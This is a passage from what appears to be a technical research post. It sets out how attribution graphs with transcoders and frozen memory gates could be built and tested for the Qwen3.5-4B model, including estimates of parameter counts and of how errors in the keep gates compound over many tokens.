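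Those autoencoders might be enough for a first graph, because they sit in the residual stream at every layer, where Kamath and colleagues placed the features for their attention graphs. A researcher could freeze the memory weights as described above and calculate the edges between neighbouring layers with a backward pass. As in those graphs, the edges through the feed-forward networks would be local approximations.

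A standard graph needs a transcoder for every feed-forward network. In Qwen3.5-4B, each of these networks has 9,216 neurons. At four features per neuron, the 32 per-layer transcoders would have about 6 billion parameters in total, 1.5 times as many as the model. Training them is manageable, and the model has no expert routing to complicate it. The software is partly ready. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.qwen3_5 module* documents an adapter that lets this open-source interpretability library load Qwen3.5 models, including their Gated DeltaNet layers.

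Researchers would then have to write freezing rules for the keys, queries, gates, SiLU factors and normalisation, and check that the edges into each feature add up to its pre-activation. Testing the graph would be harder, because an intervention on an early feature can change the keep gates of every later token, just as it can change the choice of experts. Xu and colleagues compared fixed and free routing for experts, and repeating that comparison for memory gates would show how much of the model's behaviour the frozen graph misses. The gap may be smaller than for expert switches, because the gates change smoothly, but small changes in the keep gate can compound into a large one over many tokens. If every gate fell from 0.999 to 0.998, a token a thousand steps back would retain 14% of its weight instead of 37%.
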